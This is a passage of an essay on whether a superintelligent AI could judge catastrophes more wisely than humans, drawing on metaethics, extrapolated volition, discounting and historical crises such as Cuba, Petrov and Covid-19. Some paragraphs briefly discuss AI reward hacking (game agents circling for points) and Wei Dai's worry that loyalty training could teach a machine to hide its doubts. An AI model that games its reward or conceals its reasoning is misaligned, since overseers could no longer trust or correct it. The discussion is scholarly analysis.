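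Internalism seems to link intelligence to good conduct, in an argument that Dung credits to Olle Häggström. If objective moral truths exist and minds can discover them, a superintelligence would know them and, if internalism is true, would have a motive to act on them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* supports the claim that a superintelligence would know moral truths. It argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to understand calculus, and that a mind that can work out mathematical truths should be able to work out moral ones.

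Many specialists accept at least one of these premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, who study what moral judgments are and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The figure for internalism was 41%. Based on these numbers alone, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 7% to 41%, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

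The argument also needs a stronger internalism than philosophers now defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), they apparently all reject the view that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. Depression, weakness of will or a competing desire can defeat it. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, which a machine might not meet. As the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him, Plato did hold the stronger view. He thought philosopher-kings could safely have unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it against all contrary inclinations. The case for giving a superintelligence command in a catastrophe solely because it knows what is right depends on something close to Plato's view.

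Dung grants internalism at nearly full strength and still rejects the argument. An amoralist might be a professor who writes excellent moral philosophy but feels no inclination to follow it. An internalist would say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong and merely uses the word, and would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. But the machine would kill everyone whether or not we say it had made a moral judgment. Internalism also implies that nobody could establish that a machine knows right from wrong just by reading what it writes.

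But Dung may be too quick to add that what the amoralist lacks has nothing to do with intelligence. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, think a virtuous person understands a situation more completely than others do, and that this understanding motivates them to act well. On this view, someone who remains indifferent hasn't fully understood the situation. If a machine could reach the same understanding by study, greater intelligence would tend to make it morally better. But Aristotle would doubt that study is enough without good character.

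### Ethicists and trained machines

Professional ethicists provide a rough human test of whether moral knowledge changes conduct. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures of behavior, including unpaid conference fees, unanswered student emails and rubbish left in meeting rooms. Ethicists broke the norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. Yet ethicists held stricter views on eating meat. About 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

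The study is evidence against the idea that more expertise in ethics will reliably improve behaviour. It can't show that moral knowledge never motivates anyone, because most of these duties are small and the other philosophers presumably knew a lot about right and wrong too.

Developers strongly influence what a machine pursues. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies how to score a system's behaviour, and the system learns to raise its score. Dung notes that systems can become excellent at raising almost any score, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points. He leaves open whether training on such an arbitrary reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that we also can't simply assume a superintelligence would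 understand morality only crudely.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. A company that skipped this training could build a capable model without the good behaviour.

In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer good motives from intelligence. In one study, participants read that either an AI or a man had become far better at achieving goals, whatever those goals might be. They then rated the AI or the man as more concerned with helping others and avoiding harm, and the effect was about twice as large for the AI. Someone who thinks like this might trust a machine in an emergency just because it is intelligent.

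### What "wiser" could mean without moral facts

If there are moral facts, a wiser machine gets more of them right and acts on them, though people might not like the result. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. In a pandemic, it might correctly conclude that the old should give up their hospital beds to the young, and the patients would have no obvious way to tell whether it was right or malfunctioning.

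If there are no moral facts, a machine can't be closer to the moral truth than a person. It could still be better at serving the values people have, or at noticing where those values contradict each other. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers another sense of moral progress that doesn't require one ethical theory to be true. It describes moral problems by their breadth, which is how many beings one takes into account, and their depth, which is how much reasoning is needed to work out how those beings affect one another. Limited resources force a trade-off between the two.

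A mayor planning an evacuation might remember the prisoners and the campers but fail to see that the campers' cars will block the hospital's buses. A machine with more capacity could remember both groups and foresee the blockage. But that capacity wouldn't settle how much the prisoners' safety should count, and a machine could study everyone's interests closely to exploit them.

Another difficulty arises when values share no common scale. Suppose the minister who must decide whether to reopen schools has thought hard and still cannot rank 170 weekly infections with schools closed against 430 with them open. If the two options were equally good, reducing the 430 infections to 429 would make opening schools the better choice. If she still can't rank them after that change, they were not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this inability to rank two options even after one improves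 as the mark of incommensurability.

The minister might be hesitating because she lacks knowledge that a machine could supply. But if the options really are incommensurable, there is no ranking for a superintelligence to discover. It could still do better than she did by finding a plan, such as teaching outdoors, that provides as many lessons with fewer infections. Once it ran out of such improvements, somebody would have to choose among the remaining options, and the machine's intelligence would give it no special claim to make that choice.

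Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want individual users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues. They contrast guidance that people have consented to with goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. Such consent is easier to get for a personal assistant than for a school closure, where neighbours who disagree must follow the same rule.

### What people would want after ideal reflection

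Another proposal is to measure wisdom by what people would want if they could think better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

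Residents who want to stay below a failing dam because they think it is sound would want to leave if they knew it was failing. Yudkowsky would call the "distance" between their current wish and this extrapolated wish short, because they would readily agree to leave once someone explained the danger. At a long distance, people today would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. He also considers "spread", or how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "muddle", or how far it contradicts itself.

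In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Steering everyone into one particular future requires more agreement than preventing a particular disaster. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants a young system to call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. In an emergency such as a failing dam, though, shutting down would leave the town below in danger.

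In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a strategy he called indirect normativity, in which designers specify a process for finding the right values, rather than writing the values down, and leave the machine to carry it out. Extrapolating people's volition is one such process. Another is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right, and to fall back on extrapolated volition if it concludes that there are no moral facts.

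By this standard, a machine is wiser than humans if its choices come closer to what people would endorse after ideal reflection. The standard doesn't depend on there being moral facts, and it allows that people's present values may be mistaken. *Value convergence through rational inquiry* asks whether a superintelligence that emerged in the 1800s and permitted slavery without question would have been a success. Many slaveholders would have thought so, though one hopes they would have thought differently after real reflection.

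Nothing guarantees that reflection would bring people to agree. It might drive them further apart, or lead them to different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. A zealot may wish he were more zealous, and extrapolating that wish would make him worse. Yudkowsky hopes that including people's influence on one another would help make the result kinder. People would also have trouble checking the result, because the machine would have done their reflecting for them. Yudkowsky says that between humans, the matter is settled if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he would not have a superintelligence grant every dangerous wish that person insisted on.

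Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that nobody has settled what values are, so a philosophically competent machine should be uncertain too. It then can't be sure that serving human wishes is right, because on some plausible theories it isn't. Training a machine to be loyal to people may therefore suppress its philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. If it also accepts correction from people, it will sometimes have to accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters.

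A commenter on Dai's post suggests having one system do philosophical research without regarding itself as an agent, while others follow instructions. The commenter isn't sure that this would remove the conflict, and people would still have to judge the quality of the research. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, considers whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands*, Dai worries that progress on the easier problems could give people a false sense of security about the harder ones. This is a serious objection to using idealised reflection in a crisis, because people could mistake a subtle philosophical error for wisdom, and the error could affect every decision.

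### A harm a hundred years away

Long-term vision depends on how much one cares about the distant future as well as how far ahead one can see. Suppose an industrial accident has left toxic waste near a city. Digging it up would cause about 100 deaths this year. Sealing it in the ground would cause none now, but the seal would fail in 100 years and the waste would kill about 1,000 people.

Governments often compare present and future effects using a discount rate, which makes an effect count for less with each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. At 1%, the 1,000 deaths in 100 years count as about 370, so the government should dig up the waste. At 5%, they count as about 8, so it should seal the waste in. The recommendation changes at about 2.3%.

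Two superintelligent machines could agree on when a seal will fail and how many people will die, yet give opposite advice because they discount future deaths at different rates. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why intelligence doesn't settle the matter. A man cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays, so he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could be excellent at planning. A machine that cared nothing for anyone living after 2100 could be excellent at planning too.

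Facts can justify some discounting. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone would make the waste harmless, the chance that it was still dangerous after 100 years would be about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰). A machine good at long-range prediction might estimate such chances better than people do. Economists also discount future money because they expect later generations to be richer, though this is a poor reason to discount deaths. The rest is pure time preference, counting a harm for less merely because it comes later. Experts disagree about that. In a well-known dispute over climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus at 1.5%.

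Better moral reasoning might narrow the range of discount rates. The date of a death seems an arbitrary reason to give it less weight. At a rate of 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 131 deaths in a century, or 39 billion in 500 years, which is several times the world's present population. Few people would accept that once they saw it, and a machine that pointed out such consequences might persuade them to choose a much lower rate. But a rate of zero is awkward too, because people alive now could have to make almost unlimited sacrifices for enormous numbers of future people, and many think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about distant descendants.

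If there is a moral fact about the right rate, a superintelligence might discover it. If the standard is what living people would want after reflection, the leak's victims count only as much as those people would come to care about them. In either case, the machine would also have to be motivated to use the rate it had found. If its developers had rewarded it only for keeping this year's death toll low, it might correctly explain why the government ought to dig up the waste, yet still choose to seal it in.

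## How people have decided in past catastrophes

A machine with good goals would still have to decide better than the people who make these decisions now, and their record is mixed. People may decide badly in a catastrophe because they lack information, fail to predict what will follow, or have the wrong values and accept a sacrifice they should refuse. They may also fail as a group, as when someone who knows better keeps quiet, or fail to coordinate, as when each government waits for the others to act. A machine might correct some of these faults much more easily than others.

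### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, expecting to reveal them once they were ready. In September, CIA analysts judged that he was unlikely to take such a risk. Both predictions failed on 14 October, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites.

President John F. Kennedy saw the photographs two days later and called together the advisers later known as ExComm. They spent much of the first day discussing how large an air strike should be, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. But Khrushchev didn't know the Americans had found them, so Kennedy had most of a week to reconsider. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Air force commanders couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary,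 argued for a naval blockade, which would keep more weapons from arriving and give Khrushchev a chance to retreat. The military chiefs still wanted to attack, but Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October.

The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 was a better choice than Kennedy and his advisers had reason to believe. Cuba held more than 40,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about. An air strike might well have led to an invasion, and the Soviet troops could have used those weapons against the invaders as they landed.

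On 27 October, Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 the same day without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. ExComm had agreed to bomb the anti-aircraft site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy did not order the strike. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and would remove the missiles from Turkey within months if Moscow kept that part secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

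During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back while they were still hundreds of miles from the American blockade. A day later the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, remarked that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked, and for years Americans told the story as a victory for toughness. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed its plain statement of the secret trade, in which the United States offered to take its missiles out of Turkey. Historians dispute how much the offer mattered, since Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw his missiles from Cuba before he heard of it.

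The Americans had poor information throughout the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy succeeded mainly because his advisers had time to argue him out of his first idea, an air strike, and because he would rather give up some missiles in Turkey than raise the risk of war.

### The submarine B-59

Meanwhile, the US Navy was hunting four Soviet submarines near Cuba. Each carried a nuclear torpedo, but the Navy didn't know this when it forced three of them to the surface, as Burr and Blanton (2002) explain in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Documents and testimony released by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on the submarines.

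On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal one of the submarines, B-59, to surface. In the popular version, which Nautilus repeats, two of the three senior officers wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it.

Soviet submariners' accounts are messier. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that the crew would die but sink all the enemy ships. In Orlov's account, translated by the National Security Archive, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface.

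Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the danger came after B-59 surfaced. American planes were flying low over it, shining searchlights and firing cannon past it. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer.

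Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but at a 1997 conference he played down his role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. He did say that a commander in Savitsky's position might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo.

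The failure began with poor information, since Savitsky mistook a signal for an attack and the Americans didn't know what they were provoking. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list accidents and self-control among the sources of risk when nuclear powers push each other towards war. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov showed self-control, but a lucky accident on the stairs also helped him.

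### Groupthink

Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy and many of the same advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis blamed the failure on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Doubters keep quiet, everyone takes the silence for agreement, and some members shield the leader from unwelcome opinions. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had opposed the invasion in private memos and later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

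Janis used the missile crisis as his contrasting case. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. ExComm split into smaller groups, which criticised each other's plans, and outside experts joined the discussions.

Research on groups gives some support to these precautions. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) explain that when people hear one another's opinions, they can lose the independent information that made it useful to ask several people. But discussion can also lead a group to a better answer. Yang and Sandberg add that how members interact matters more to a group's performance than their individual skill, though some psychologists have found that members' own intelligence explains most of that performance.

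Janis knew how his cases had turned out when he chose them, and laboratory tests of his theory have given mixed results. ExComm was also less of a model than he thought. Good discussion had steered Kennedy away from an air strike, but on 27 October most members opposed giving up the missiles in Turkey, and he consulted only a handful of them before making the secret offer that led to the settlement.

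### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from the country's new missile-detection satellites. Relations with the United States were very poor, as a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

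Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was also an engineer who knew the system well and didn't trust it.

Some invented figures show why this was good reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in 10,000, and the satellites gave a false alarm one night in 100. About 99 alarms in 100 would then be false. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but most false alarms would show that few, the chance that this alarm was real falls to about one in 10,000. A machine could do the same calculation if it had the same knowledge of American strategy. The satellite computer was only a detector and had no such knowledge, so Petrov's success tells us little about how people compare with a machine that can weigh a warning against everything else it knows.

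Petrov said afterwards that he had been only about 50% sure the alarm was false. At those odds, his decision reflected his values as well as his prediction, because he also had to weigh which mistake would be worse. If he dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have less time to retaliate, but if he confirmed a false one, they might start a nuclear war.

The evidence doesn't show that Petrov saved the world, though many people credit him with it. He had no power to launch anything. Russian officials have said that a retaliatory strike would have required confirmation from several systems, and Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that a satellite warning alone would have been enough. But Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, and nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had reported one.

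### Britain's response to COVID-19

The British government had nearly three months between the first warnings of Covid-19 from China and its first lockdown, while Kennedy had days to decide and Petrov had minutes. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chaired the public inquiry that examined how the government used that time. In November 2025 she summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late", and in the *Module 2 Report* she called February 2020 "a lost month".

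Poor information was part of the failure. With little testing, officials couldn't tell how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. By 12 March containment had failed, but the government's scientific advisers didn't know this, so they did not recommend changing policy. According to the BBC's account of the inquiry's report, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. This was a coordination problem, because each country can wait for another to go first while the virus spreads in all of them.

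The experts could also have been clearer. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* reports that advisers concluded early that the virus could be devastating, but for more than two months did not clearly tell the government or the public about their growing fears. They left the official risk level at "moderate" until 12 March. Ireland's (2025) *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until March.

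On 13 March it became clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett rejects the criticism that this order was wrong. She thinks ministers had no choice by then, but only because they had failed to act sooner. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* suggests that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

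The inquiry's first report, on the country's preparations, had already identified groupthink as a "systemic flaw". Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* reports that Hallett blamed ministers, officials and experts for thinking alike about the threats the country faced. She recommended red teams, groups whose job is to attack a plan. Frequent staff changes had also erased much of what the government had learned from earlier emergency exercises.

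Groupthink describes Britain's pandemic preparations better than its response to Covid-19. Officials had planned mainly for influenza, and few people challenged that assumption. But Janis used the term for a close-knit group whose members want to agree, whereas Hallett found a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the heart of government in 2020. Johnson often sidelined his cabinet, so many people who might have objected never had the chance. The main scientific committee, SAGE, gave ministers a single consensus view. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counted 105 SAGE meetings over two years and more than 350 scientists who took part in its work. She praised its advice but said the government had never made its aims clear to the committee.

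The decisions made in the autumn of 2020 are harder to excuse, because by then scientists understood the virus far better, testing had improved, and experts had been predicting a second wave since the spring. Ministers in England still chose weak restrictions instead of a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten its rules but waited until 23 October to begin a two-week lockdown. Northern Ireland's divided ministers chose four weeks of restrictions after hearing that six were needed.

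Ministers already had a good forecast, so better information and prediction would not have been enough. They were reluctant to impose a certain and visible harm to avoid a larger one a few weeks later. If a machine had only advised them, they might have been just as reluctant.

### How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented

Hallett's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The number comes from a model, because nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown.

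Suppose infections double every three and a half days until the government acts, then decline at a rate that doesn't depend on when it acts. Infections quadruple in a week, so a government that acts a week earlier prevents three quarters of the infections that would have followed. If infections double only once a week, it prevents half. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the virus was spreading before the government acted.

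*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) used a more detailed model that treated care homes separately and was fitted to several kinds of regional data. It estimated that an earlier lockdown could have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), which would mean about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

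*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) reports a larger effect. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced confirmed cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June, and the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. Locking down two weeks earlier would have prevented 93% of cases. This is close to what the simple model predicts, because if one week leaves 26% of cases, two weeks leave 26% of 26%, or about 7%.

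In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), Ed Humpherson objected that the inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of its figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the imaginary scenario moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the compulsory lockdown. The figure of 23,000 deaths is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by doing everything a week sooner, and we can learn little from it about how many compulsion alone would have saved. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too strong, but replied that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence.

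Some critics reject the figure. UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls a reduction of almost half from one extra week "simply not credible". But an average across many countries doesn't measure how many deaths an extra week would have prevented in England while infections were multiplying. The critics have a stronger argument when they point out that lockdowns also caused harm, which a count of COVID-19 deaths leaves out.

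Even 10,000 avoidable deaths would make the British response an easy standard for a machine to beat. Some other governments set a harder one.

### Governments that acted early

New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and locked down on 25 March, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths. The UK had locked down two days earlier, after recording more than 300 deaths. New Zealand's pandemic plan, like Britain's, was designed to make an influenza epidemic less severe, but ministers tried to eliminate the virus instead. By 8 June the country had no known active cases. It had recorded 25 deaths by the end of the year, in a population of about five million.

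New Zealand's ministers handled Covid-19 better than Britain's chiefly in their values and their prediction, accepting large, immediate losses while the danger still looked small. They also had advantages unrelated to wisdom. New Zealand is a remote group of islands, and the virus arrived late enough for them to see what was happening in Italy, though Britain's ministers had seen that too. New Zealand's policy left many citizens stranded abroad waiting for places in quarantine, so someone who gives more weight to freedom of movement might judge it less favourably.

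Scotland is a closer comparison with England. Scottish ministers quickly imposed strict local measures in autumn 2020, and Hallett found that cases grew more gradually and that Scotland avoided a national lockdown that season. But the Scottish ministers were as slow as other ministers to respond to the more contagious Alpha variant that winter.

China's record is even more mixed. *Effect of Implementation of the Lockdown on the Number of COVID-19 Deaths* (Palladino, Bollon et al., 2020) attributes much of China's success to containment in Hubei province very early in the epidemic, and contrasts this with Europe's slower response. But police in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the disease. China's government coordinated well once it decided to act, though it might have acted sooner if officials had not suppressed information.

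### The Montreal Protocol

*Singularity and Coordination Problems* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2021) argues that the pandemic showed that poor coordination is humanity's biggest problem in managing threats to its existence. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that people can sometimes coordinate over a very long period.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. Yang and Sandberg describe Molina, Rowland and their colleague Paul Crutzen as a committed minority, a few people who are hardly swayed by others' opinions and can eventually change the views of a much larger group. In 1985 a British team reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

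NASA's software had flagged the very low satellite readings as suspect, and NASA's researchers were still checking them when the British published. In a popular but incorrect version of this story, NASA's computers had thrown the readings away. Like Petrov, the researchers had to decide whether a strange reading was real or an instrument error, but this time the reading was correct.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. To discourage countries from staying out, members restricted trade in CFCs with those that did. From 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Governments also met regularly to revise the targets as the science improved, and they soon replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined. In 2022 the scientists who review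 the treaty's progress expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

When governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the 1980s, they accepted costs for a benefit that people will still be receiving in the 2060s. This is evidence against the idea that humans cannot plan beyond the next election. But the problem was easier than many others, because a few companies made most CFCs and could produce substitutes at an affordable price.

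### Luck, hindsight and the missing cases

Ministers have to act before they can know which of the warnings judged by a later inquiry will come true. In 2009, several governments bought large stocks of vaccine against a swine flu that turned out to be mild, and critics accused them of overreacting. Hallett made some allowance for this, writing that ministers faced extreme pressure and often had no good option. Her criticism of how they handled the second wave is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because they had received the warnings and the advice in time.

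A good outcome can make a bad decision look wise. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy had put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A decision that carries a one-in-three chance of war will end peacefully two times in three, so peace alone doesn't show that Kennedy decided well. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised him to bomb the missiles, credited the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

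The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that people overestimate how well leaders can control nuclear weapons, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. If Ketov's account of B-59 is right, a clear stairway might have changed the outcome even if Arkhipov's judgement had been the same. If historians credit such an escape to skilful management, later leaders may take greater risks.

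Scholars still disagree about how dangerous past nuclear crises were. *How to think about nuclear crises* (2019) explains that some think the threat of nuclear use is generally remote, while others consider such crises extremely dangerous. Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, acknowledges much debate about which incidents were really close calls.

The list of known cases is also incomplete. B-59's officers and their colleagues kept its story quiet for almost 40 years, and governments keep other records secret. The political scientist Bennett therefore treats the known close calls as a lower bound on the danger. He recommends comparing them with crises in which leaders never seriously considered using nuclear weapons. This comparison could help identify what makes nuclear use more likely.

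Some cases may be missing from history because nobody would have survived to record them. If each of ten nuclear crises had a 1% chance of ending in general war, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 35%. A peaceful record therefore seems to favour the lower risk. But if a general war would leave no historians, any historian looking back will find ten peaceful endings, whichever risk is the true one. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may still count their own survival as evidence that the danger was small. In a simulation, researchers can run a crisis to its end and study the result even if it is general war.

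### Restraint against orders and instruments

People who want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons can cite several cases in which someone did not act as a plan or an instrument indicated. Kennedy did not bomb the anti-aircraft site, although ExComm had already agreed to. Petrov rejected the computer's warning. Arkhipov, by most accounts, calmed a captain who believed he was at war. Chatham House finds that human judgement has frequently prevented nuclear use in near misses. A simple automatic system that followed the plan or the sensor would have escalated in 1962 and raised the alarm in 1983. Fear may also have helped, since a person who dreads starting a war has a strong reason to recheck the evidence.

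But human decisions also created the danger, including those of Savitsky, the people who sent him to sea with a nuclear torpedo, and those who dropped explosives around his submarine. People can also misread an instrument that is working properly. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's system showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had a few minutes to decide, and he shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reports.

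The scepticism that made Petrov famous can also be disastrous. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who was expecting a flight of American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began less than an hour later. Like Petrov, Tyler had an ordinary explanation for an alarming signal on a new system.

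## Forecasting contests and statistical rules against expert judgement

Petrov and Tyler each dismissed an alarm, and only Petrov was right. Single cases like these can't establish whose judgement deserves trust, because anyone can be lucky once. Psychologists have therefore compared people with formal rules over large numbers of predictions, and recently forecasters have competed with AI systems. Forecasting is only part of deciding wisely, but researchers can measure it far better than the rest.

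### Statistical rules

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began the comparison in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms an overall judgement, while in statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. To predict whether a prisoner will break parole, for example, a psychiatrist might read his file and interview him, whereas a rule might add a point for each earlier conviction and subtract one for a steady job. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the rule did roughly as well as the experts or better.

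*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. This advantage is modest, but it came from simple arithmetic, long before large language models existed. Rules also give the same answer to the same facts at any hour.

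Meehl described a kind of case in which people should overrule the formula. If a rule correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Tuesdays, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Catastrophes are full of such unusual facts. Petrov, for example, doubted the satellite warning because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. But Meehl and his colleagues later concluded that experts see exceptions too often, and Tyler also thought he knew of one. Modern AI weakens this argument for human control, since a language model can read about the broken leg, while Meehl's equations had no variable for it.

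### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if two conditions hold. The situation must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that stockbrokers who pick individual stocks fail the first condition. The teaching text *Expertise* adds that most of the fields in which simple rules beat experts lacked one condition or the other. Judges, for instance, get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

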